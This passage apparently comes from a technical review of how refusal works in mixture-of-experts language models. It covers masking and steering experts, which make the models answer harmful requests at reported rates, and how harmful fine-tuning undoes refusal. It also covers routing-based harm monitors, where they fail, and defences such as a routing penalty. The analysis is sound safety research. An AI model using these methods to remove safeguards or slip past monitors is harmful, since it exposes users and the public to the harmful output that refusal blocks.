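The 22-point drop that *SAFEX* reported after masking 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B looks unusually large compared with these results. When Siddiky and colleagues masked ten experts in the same model, refusals fell by one with gradient selection and by four with difference scores. The two studies used different test requests and selection rules, so *SAFEX* may have found more important experts, but its masking may also have done more general damage to the model.

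Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the *SAFEX* masking damages models. They reproduced it in six models as a comparison for their own method. On average, the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 8.9% to 32.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 77.8% to 50.1%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, MMLU accuracy fell from 83.3% to 54.8%, a slightly larger drop than Su and colleagues measured after removing the three super experts.

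It would be worth checking whether the reproduced list includes any of those three. The models still wrote harmful answers, so they kept some ability to follow requests. The accuracy figures come from only 228 questions, and the researchers didn't mask random experts for comparison. Even so, such a large drop in accuracy makes it hard to attribute the change in refusal to a dedicated refusal mechanism.

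### How much can one expert's output change refusal?

Marbut and colleagues left the experts running and changed what the model did with their outputs. They started from an existing method for dense models, which measures the average difference in the model's internal state between harmful and harmless prompts, then removes that difference while the model replies. They applied it to the combined output of a whole layer, then calculated the corresponding difference from the output of a single expert.

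The tests covered three models with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with a longer prompt containing general safety guidelines. Only full answers counted as successes, so unusable replies do not inflate the results. The reported results include no accuracy tests on harmless tasks.

The researchers chose the single expert in two ways. A "free" expert could come from any layer if its difference score exceeded a threshold. A "fixed" expert had to come from the layer that worked best for the full-layer method. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model fully answered. The last column is calculated from reported ratios.

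| Model | System prompt | Unmodified | Full layer | One free expert | One fixed expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 10 | 94 | 73 | 65 |
| | Short | 0 | 66 | 74 | 35 |
| | Longer | 0 | 83 | 28 | 13 |
| Mixtral | None | 46 | 92 | 88 | 45 |
| | Short | 8 | 77 | 21 | 7 |
| | Longer | 6 | 77 | 72 | 1 |
| OLMoE | None | 64 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| | Short | 35 | 94 | 79 | 94 |
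| | Longer | 52 | 93 | 75 | 88 |

On average, the free expert produced 78% as many full answers as the full-layer method, and the fixed expert produced 54% as many. Using all the active experts in one layer together did little or no better than using one, reaching 78% when the researchers could choose the layer and 61% when they could not.

These percentages somewhat overstate the effect because they include requests the model would have answered anyway. An intervention with no effect would score 27% on average, and 71% in OLMoE without a system prompt. If we subtract the unmodified model's answers from both counts, the free expert produces about 73% of the full-layer effect and the fixed expert about 45%.

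The correction matters most in Mixtral. Without a system prompt, the model answered 45 requests with the intervention and 46 without it, so the fixed expert had no measurable effect. Before the correction, it appears to achieve 49% of the full-layer result.

Recovery measures how well an intervention works. It doesn't divide the effect among experts, so two experts could each achieve 78%, and a 78% recovery does not mean that one expert is responsible for 78% of refusal. The effects also don't simply add up. When the researchers combined the differences from two experts in GPT-OSS 20B, the model answered at most 5% of the requests.

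The difference between the free and fixed experts suggests that several layers contain signals related to refusal. The layer where the full-layer method works best need not contain the most effective expert. The full-layer method can also use the part of the signal that bypasses the experts.

### Why a system prompt makes a difference

With no system prompt, the two interventions fixed to the full-layer location (one expert and all active experts) achieved an average of 76% of the full-layer result. The average fell to 54% with the short instruction and 43% with the longer prompt. The researchers report 46% for the two prompted settings together, although the figures in their table average 49%.

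Part of the decline comes from the unmodified models, which answered fewer harmful requests when given a safety prompt. After the same correction as before, the three averages are about 55%, 47% and 36%. The remaining decline is clearest in GPT-OSS 20B. The results for free experts vary too much to show a consistent pattern.

Marbut and colleagues suggest two routes to refusal. Experts may store the tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, while attention may carry out instructions from the system prompt. This fits earlier evidence that attention retrieves information from the text. But the researchers didn't isolate attention's contribution, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. If it is correct, experts selected without a system prompt may account for less of the refusal in deployed chatbots, which usually have a system prompt.

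### Do high routing scores find the effective experts?

The researchers tested difference scores as a selection method by calculating the rank correlation between the scores and the model's tendency to begin a refusal after the intervention. They also compared experts above the difference-score threshold with random experts below it, using short replies to 25 harmful requests. The p-values come from a one-sided Mann–Whitney test of whether the experts above the threshold worked better.

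| Model | System prompt | Rank correlation | Average answered, high difference score | Average answered, random | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | −0.21 | 32% | 12% | below 0.01 |
| | Short | 0.32 | 20% | 10% | below 0.01 |
| | Longer | −0.02 | 19% | 13% | 0.02 |
| Mixtral | None | 0.16 | 25% | 23% | 0.20 |
| | Short | 0.08 | 4% | 21% | 1.00 |
| | Longer | 0.21 | 6% | 13% | 1.00 |
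| OLMoE | None | 0.10 | 27% | 28% | 0.74 |
| | Short | 0.28 | 33% | 27% | 0.23 |
| | Longer | −0.35 | 41% | 41% | 0.35 |

If experts with high difference scores were the best targets, the correlations should be strongly negative, because an effective intervention makes refusal less likely. The nine correlations range from −0.35 to 0.32, and six are positive.

The comparison with random experts favours difference scores only in GPT-OSS 20B. This is surprising because that model spreads its routing almost evenly over the experts it chooses for each token. In Mixtral with a system prompt, the random experts did better on average. The p-values there are 1.00 because the test was one-sided and could only detect an advantage for difference scores.

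The researchers also looked for the expert whose harmful–harmless difference most resembled that of the full layer. In seven of the nine settings, this expert's difference score was too low for it to qualify as a "free" expert, so selecting by difference score would have excluded an expert that appears closely aligned with the full-layer signal.

A plausible explanation, mentioned earlier, is that scores computed on prompts find the experts that detect harm and miss those that produce refusals. But Marbut and colleagues also built their interventions from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, so neither measurement directly targets how refusals are produced. They could test the explanation by scoring experts on refusals and answers to the same request, as SteerMoE does, and repeating the comparison with random experts.

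### Why masking and steering can disagree

Marbut and colleagues use steering, which means changing a model's internal state. Steering shows whether the harm-related information in an expert's output can be used to change refusal, while masking shows what the model loses without the expert, once the router has replaced it.

Suppose an expert copies its input to its output. If the input contains a harm signal, the output will too, and steering with that signal might strongly suppress refusal. But masking the expert might have no effect, because the residual stream also carries the signal.

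Conversely, an expert might always produce the same output, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, and later layers might need that output to refuse. There would then be no difference for this kind of steering to remove, but masking the expert could still lower refusal.

Marbut and colleagues also had every expert process every prompt when calculating its difference score. An expert that the router rarely uses could therefore produce a strong steering effect, even though masking it would hardly change the model's normal behaviour. Siddiky and colleagues' masking tests, rather than this steering result, provide evidence that masking experts with high difference scores fails, at least for the models and set sizes they tested.

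### What pushes Sarvam-30B towards refusal

Kompella and Mahajan estimated that, in Sarvam-30B, the last layer's shared expert and a few routed experts two or three layers earlier push the model towards refusal, while the last layer's attention pushes it away. Because these were only estimates, the researchers also changed some of the components and measured the results.

They tried to make the model refuse harmful requests it had previously answered. They also measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexity relative to the unmodified model.

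| Change in the last layer | Harmful requests newly refused | Relative perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve attention's contribution | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce attention's contribution to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the MoE block's contribution | 50%, from six requests, with degraded replies | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's contribution | 0% | 23.7 |

Halving attention's contribution increased refusals with little damage to the model, which refused only one of 35 harmless requests. This supports the conclusion that late attention reduces refusal. Larger reductions damaged the model more and increased refusals less.

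The evidence about the shared expert is weaker. Tripling its contribution destroyed the model's fluency, so we can't infer much about the expert's normal role from the absence of new refusals. Kompella and Mahajan don't report removing the expert, which would test whether refusal depends on it. They also write that the shared expert can change refusal with few side effects, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% result and the 23.7-fold rise in perplexity.

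Their best-controlled result comes from changing the model's internal harm signal rather than individual experts. Repeatedly strengthening this signal in a middle layer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless ones. A random change of the same size affected about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm signal therefore influences refusal, even though its direction is almost unrelated to the late change that accompanies a refusal.

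Qwen3-30B-A3B shows the same opposition between a late MoE block and attention. Strengthening its MoE blocks raised the refusal rate by 24 points, to 59%, but strengthening them further broke the model's text. This model has no shared expert, so the pattern doesn't require one.

### What a list of routed experts leaves out

Selecting experts by routing score misses the shared experts, and masking the selected routed experts leaves the shared ones active. Any refusals that remain could depend partly on the shared experts, so a weak masking effect would not prove that experts as a whole matter little for refusal.

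Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, looked for safety-related neurons in four models with shared experts. These neurons were between 63% and 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed experts.

DeepSeek-MoE uses two shared and six routed experts per token in each layer, and the density of safety-related neurons in its shared experts is 88% of that in the routed ones. If all experts are the same size and the chosen routed experts have average density, the shared experts supply about 23% of the safety-related neurons active on a token. This count does not measure how strongly refusal depends on those neurons, but it suggests that researchers should report the effect of changing the shared experts as well as the effect of masking routed ones.

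Such a list also omits attention. Even for Mixtral and OLMoE, which have no shared experts, researchers need to test attention before attributing all of a model's refusals to routed experts.

### What happens when researchers force a route?

Researchers can also make a model use chosen experts instead of removing them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B with sequences of experts across many layers. They built each sequence from the experts the model normally uses for a type of text, such as clock times or words about religion, and compared it with a random sequence.

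When the model was completing computer code, forcing the clock-time sequence raised the share of digits in its output from 9% to 79%. With the random sequence, the share was 2%. The religion sequence made religious words about seven times as likely as the random sequence did, but their total probability was still below 1% and the generated text hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the difference to self-reinforcement, since writing one digit makes the model more likely to write others. Forcing the sequence for only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%. They didn't test refusal, but it might work similarly, because an opening apology makes a full refusal more likely. If so, an expert that affects only the first few words could greatly change the refusal rate while contributing little to the rest of the reply.

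Forcing a model to use an expert doesn't show that the model depends on it. The intervention also gave the forced experts far more weight than usual, about 0.96 compared with 0.42 for a natural top choice. When Athmaram and colleagues instead removed one expert that the model had selected on its own, they found no reliable drop in word probability compared with removing a matched expert. For religion, the difference was −0.26 percentage points (95% interval −0.62 to 0.04). The model may compensate for a single missing expert, and removing a whole sequence might have a clearer effect.

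This contrasts with the attribution results in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which tested 30 OLMoE experts on prompts designed to activate them. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word it was supposed to promote. An expert can apparently contribute a lot by this measure without being necessary, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

Zhang and colleagues kept the experts the same and instead changed the information they receive. Averaged over six models, one such change led to harmful answers for 14.6% of requests when routing could shift in response, and for 53.3% when the researchers kept the original routing. Accuracy on MMLU was 67.8%, ten points lower than for the unmodified models.

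Like their routing comparisons described earlier, this is evidence that refusal doesn't depend mainly on which experts the router picks. As the researchers acknowledge, some experts could still matter for refusal, because the same expert can produce a different output when its input changes. Masking candidate experts one at a time, while keeping the rest of the routing fixed, would help show whether any of them do.

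## Which defences can rely on a selected set?

Whether a defence needs evidence that the selected experts cause refusal depends on how it uses them. Monitoring uses a model's routing to flag unsafe requests, so it only needs routing on new harmful prompts to keep differing from routing on harmless ones. Protection during fine-tuning is meant to preserve refusal by preserving routing while a customer trains the model on new data, so it needs a causal link between the two. Repair changes the weights of selected experts to make a model refuse more, so changing those experts must affect refusal on requests that weren't used to select them.

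### Monitoring without reading the prompts

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, built a monitor for a cloud provider that must account to a regulator for harmful use of its model without handing over users' prompts. The provider exports only the number of GPU threads (parallel units of work on the chip) that each expert used while the model read the prompt. In OLMoE, an expert's thread count rose in proportion to the number of tokens the router sent it, so the count can stand in for routing.

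1. For each request, calculate every expert's share of the work in its layer, plus four statistics per layer that describe how widely the work is spread. In OLMoE, this gives 1,024 shares and 64 layer statistics.
2. Score each of these features by how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts, and by whether the difference keeps the same sign across datasets and resampled data.
3. Keep the features with the highest scores. If many features carry some signal, keep more of them.
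4. Train a linear classifier on these features to produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and flag requests that score above 0.5.

Step 2 resembles stability selection but has no bound on false selections. The method also slightly penalizes features from late layers, because they may be specific to one dataset.

They made a harmless twin for each harmful prompt by replacing the harmful words and keeping the phrasing. They then left out one collection of harmful requests at a time, trained the monitor on the others, and tested it on the one left out. Across four models, two types of GPU and four test collections, the AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

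This is good evidence that the association carries over to other collections, although similar requests may appear in more than one of them. Lv and colleagues don't report whether the monitor kept the same experts each time, but that matters little for monitoring, because a monitor can combine many weak signals. If the use of each of 100 experts differed by 0.3 standard deviations between harmful and harmless prompts, and the experts varied independently, one expert would give an AUROC of 0.58 and all 100 would give 0.98. Real experts are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but the monitor could still lose a few experts without becoming much less accurate.

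Mixtral may be a harder case, and *RouteScan* did not test it. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* found that covering 80% of the routing took an average of 154 of the model's 256 experts on harmful prompts and 151 on harmless ones. Activation separated the two kinds of prompt only modestly. Marbut and colleagues also saw few apparent safety experts in Mixtral.

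### False alarms and jailbreaks

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one type of GPU, the monitor's accuracy on the HarmBench collection was 88.75%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.899. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as the pairing implies, these figures mean that the monitor flagged every harmful prompt and 22.5% of the harmless ones. In the best result, for OLMoE on the AdvBench collection, the same calculation shows that it flagged about 98% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones.

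If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 226 would be correct at the HarmBench rates, and about one in 11 at the AdvBench rates. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms, because few harmless requests are phrased like harmful ones. But the twins lack the harmful words, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor flags harmless requests that contain them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

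Lv and colleagues also trained the monitor on direct requests and one type of jailbreak, then tested it on two other types. The AUROC was at least 0.954 in both models tested, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell as low as 84.7%, so the ranking of prompts carried over better than the threshold did.

The harmless prompts in this test were matched to the direct requests and apparently contained no jailbreak wording. The monitor may therefore have detected the extra text that jailbreaks add. One of its layer statistics, the share of experts that a prompt uses at least once, tends to rise with prompt length. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording would show how much of the result depends on that extra text.

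The thread counts also reveal some information about a prompt's subject. In a privacy test, a classifier had partial success in identifying which medical prompts concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario absent from its training data. An attempt to reconstruct the prompts recovered none of the exact sensitive details. If the monitor relies partly on subject, as many expert selections probably do, its accuracy could fall when users start asking about other kinds of harm. The provider would need to test it regularly on new labelled prompts.

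### Protection during fine-tuning

When companies let customers fine-tune their models, a few harmful examples in the data can undo much of a model's refusal training, and even harmless data can weaken it. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song, Shin and Son found that as fine-tuning went on, routing on harmful prompts moved further from the original model's routing and the share of unsafe replies rose. This correlation is weak evidence that the change in routing causes unsafe replies, since any two quantities that grow throughout training will be correlated. It is more informative to prevent the change in routing and measure how the share of unsafe replies is affected.

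Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 under the title *SafeMoE*, adds a penalty for changes in routing:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{nL} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \sum_{i} p_{l,i}(x) \ln \frac{p_{l,i}(x)}{q_{l,i}(x)}$$

Here $p_{l,i}(x)$ is the probability that the original model's router gives expert $i$ in layer $l$ at the last token of harmful prompt $x$, and $q_{l,i}(x)$ is the same probability in the model during fine-tuning. The sum over experts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The penalty averages this divergence over $n$ prompts and $L$ layers. By default, the researchers use 100 harmful prompts and apply the penalty once per pass through the customer's data.

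The method doesn't need a selected set, because the penalty covers all the experts in each layer. The penalty gives more weight to experts that the router favours, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. In the toy layer from the first section, the router scores were 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The penalty is 0.39 if fine-tuning swaps the scores of experts 1 and 2, and 0.16 if it swaps those of experts 3 and 4. Halving the temperature doubles all the scores before they become probabilities, which raises the first penalty to 1.46 and lowers the second to 0.12. A low temperature therefore works like a gradual selection of the top experts, but without a cutoff that an expert could cross after a small change in the prompts.

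The researchers call these top experts safety-critical but identify them only by routing probability on harmful prompts. As with selection by activation frequency, many of the selected experts may be used for general language processing.

The table shows the results for three models, each fine-tuned on a customer task with some harmful examples mixed in. The original models gave unsafe replies to at most 3% of the test requests.

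| Model | Task | Unsafe replies, no penalty | Unsafe replies, with penalty | Task score, no penalty | Task score, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | Summarising dialogue | 62% | 5% | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| | Database queries | 64% | 17% | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summarising dialogue | 49% | 0% | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| | Database queries | 37% | 1% | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summarising dialogue | 70% | 1% | 52.0 | 51.0 |
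| | Database queries | 72% | 4% | 70.1 | 69.1 |

Adding safe examples to the training data is a simpler defence, but it still left 46% of OLMoE's replies on the dialogue task unsafe. In five larger models trained only on harmful examples, the penalty reduced the share of unsafe replies from 67–84% to 2–8%.

With the penalty, training OLMoE took about 2% longer, and task scores fell by at most one point. The drop was small partly because the researchers chose the temperature so that accuracy would fall by no more than about 1%. The penalty didn't prevent all the damage from fine-tuning. GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.4% on general exam questions before fine-tuning, 77.5% after fine-tuning without the penalty, and 79.6% after fine-tuning with it.

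### Does the penalty work by protecting experts?

In most of these experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention weights. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so routing changed only because the routers received different vectors. A defence that froze the weights of 12 selected experts would therefore have had no effect in those cases.

The penalty must therefore have worked by keeping these vectors close to their original values, at least in the directions that affect the router scores. Refusal may have survived because the right experts processed the harmful prompts, or because attention and later layers still received the information that refusal depends on. Researchers could test this by penalising changes in the same number of random directions instead. If that protected refusal equally well, routing would have no special role.

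The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights in OLMoE, and the penalty reduced unsafe replies from 58% to 2%. They take this to confirm that routing is central to safety, but the vectors could also explain the result.

Keeping the routing unchanged doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse. *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RASET, reports that safety behaviour can change with little change in routing. A routing penalty would hardly increase in response to such a change. This is less of a problem for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because its customers supply the data but don't control the training method. But anyone who has the model's weights can leave the penalty out.

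This defence can work without a stable list of experts, but its 100 harmful prompts must represent the requests that the model will receive later. On a second collection of harmful requests, the three fine-tuned models gave unsafe replies to 3% to 10% of the requests with the penalty, and 33% to 83% without it. The protection therefore extends beyond one test set, but these results don't show whether it extends to other languages.

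Applying the penalty only to the upper half of OLMoE's layers protected refusal about as well as applying it to all of them. In Sarvam-30B's last layer, the lists of harm-related experts shared almost no experts between languages, so a company with customers in several languages should probably include harmful prompts in each language.

### Repairing selected experts

The published version of *SAFEX* adds an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned selected experts to improve refusal. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two narrow matrices:

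$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 2,000 by 1,000, it contains 2 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 2,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, so there are only 24,000 numbers to train.

The researchers trained such corrections in three configurations: the control experts only, the control and detection experts together, and all the experts. According to the *SAFEX* slides, they produced "safe" and "toxic" corrections and merged them into the weights of individual experts. Adding a safe correction strengthens safe behaviour, and subtracting a toxic one suppresses unsafe replies. They subtracted the toxic corrections from the control experts.

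The abstract states that this improved refusal under adversarial prompts without retraining the whole model, and the slides call the improvement significant. Neither gives the gain in percentage points for each configuration. The sizes matter because a repair that gained 20 points from the control experts and 22 from all the experts would support relying on a small selected set, but gains of 3 and 22 points would not.

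Even with those figures, the three configurations couldn't show whether the selection matters. Training the control experts might work just because they process many tokens from harmful requests, so any correction to them has a large effect on the reply. Testing this requires a fourth configuration that trains random experts matched to the control experts in number, layer and activity, as in a masking test.

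Without matching for activity, busier experts would have an advantage in training. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert that processes 20% of the tokens receives 3.2 times as many training examples as an average one.

Repairing the selected experts may work little better than repairing random ones, because difference scores mostly failed to beat random selection in the steering tests by Marbut and colleagues. A repair can also succeed even if refusal did not originally depend on the repaired experts, because training can give an expert a new role. If random experts did equally well, the repair would still be useful, but it would provide no evidence that the selected experts are safety-critical.

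The repaired model must also still answer harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Its fluency needs testing too, as the damage to Sarvam-30B's text showed.

### When only seven of 12 experts recur

Suppose a developer selects 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and builds a defence around them. Repeating the selection on new prompts again produces 12 experts, but only seven were on the original list. The Jaccard overlap is 7/17, or 0.41. This is far higher than expected for two uniformly random lists, but the five experts that changed can still cause serious problems for the defence.

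**Monitoring.** This example assumes that the use of each original expert differs by 0.8 standard deviations between harmful and harmless prompts, and that the experts vary independently. A monitor that adds up their activity and flags 5% of harmless prompts would then catch 87% of harmful ones. If the five experts that dropped out carry no signal on the new prompts, they only add noise, and the monitor would catch 49%. If they keep half their signal, it would catch 71%. The smaller loss is more likely, because experts often drop off a list when their scores fall slightly below the cutoff. The developer can also recover most of the loss by retraining the monitor on the new prompts.

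**Protection during fine-tuning.** A penalty on all routing, as in SafeMoE, doesn't use the list, so a change in the selected set doesn't affect it. A penalty restricted to the original 12 would leave five of the new experts unprotected. If masking all 12 new experts lowered refusal by 22 points, as masking the *SAFEX* control experts did, and each contributed equally, fine-tuning could remove about 9 points without triggering the penalty. The effects of experts don't simply add up, so the real figure could be higher or lower. The developer may also notice the problem late, because tests on the original prompts would still give good results.

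**Repair.** Suppose correcting the 12 original experts raised refusal by 24 points on the original prompts, two per expert. If only the seven recurring experts help on the new prompts, the gain falls to 14 points. If correcting any busy experts would have worked equally well, the gain may not fall at all. In either case, the corrections to the five non-recurring experts remain in the model and also apply to ordinary text. If those five are in different layers, are about as busy as the average expert and receive tokens independently of one another, 28% of all tokens pass through at least one of them.
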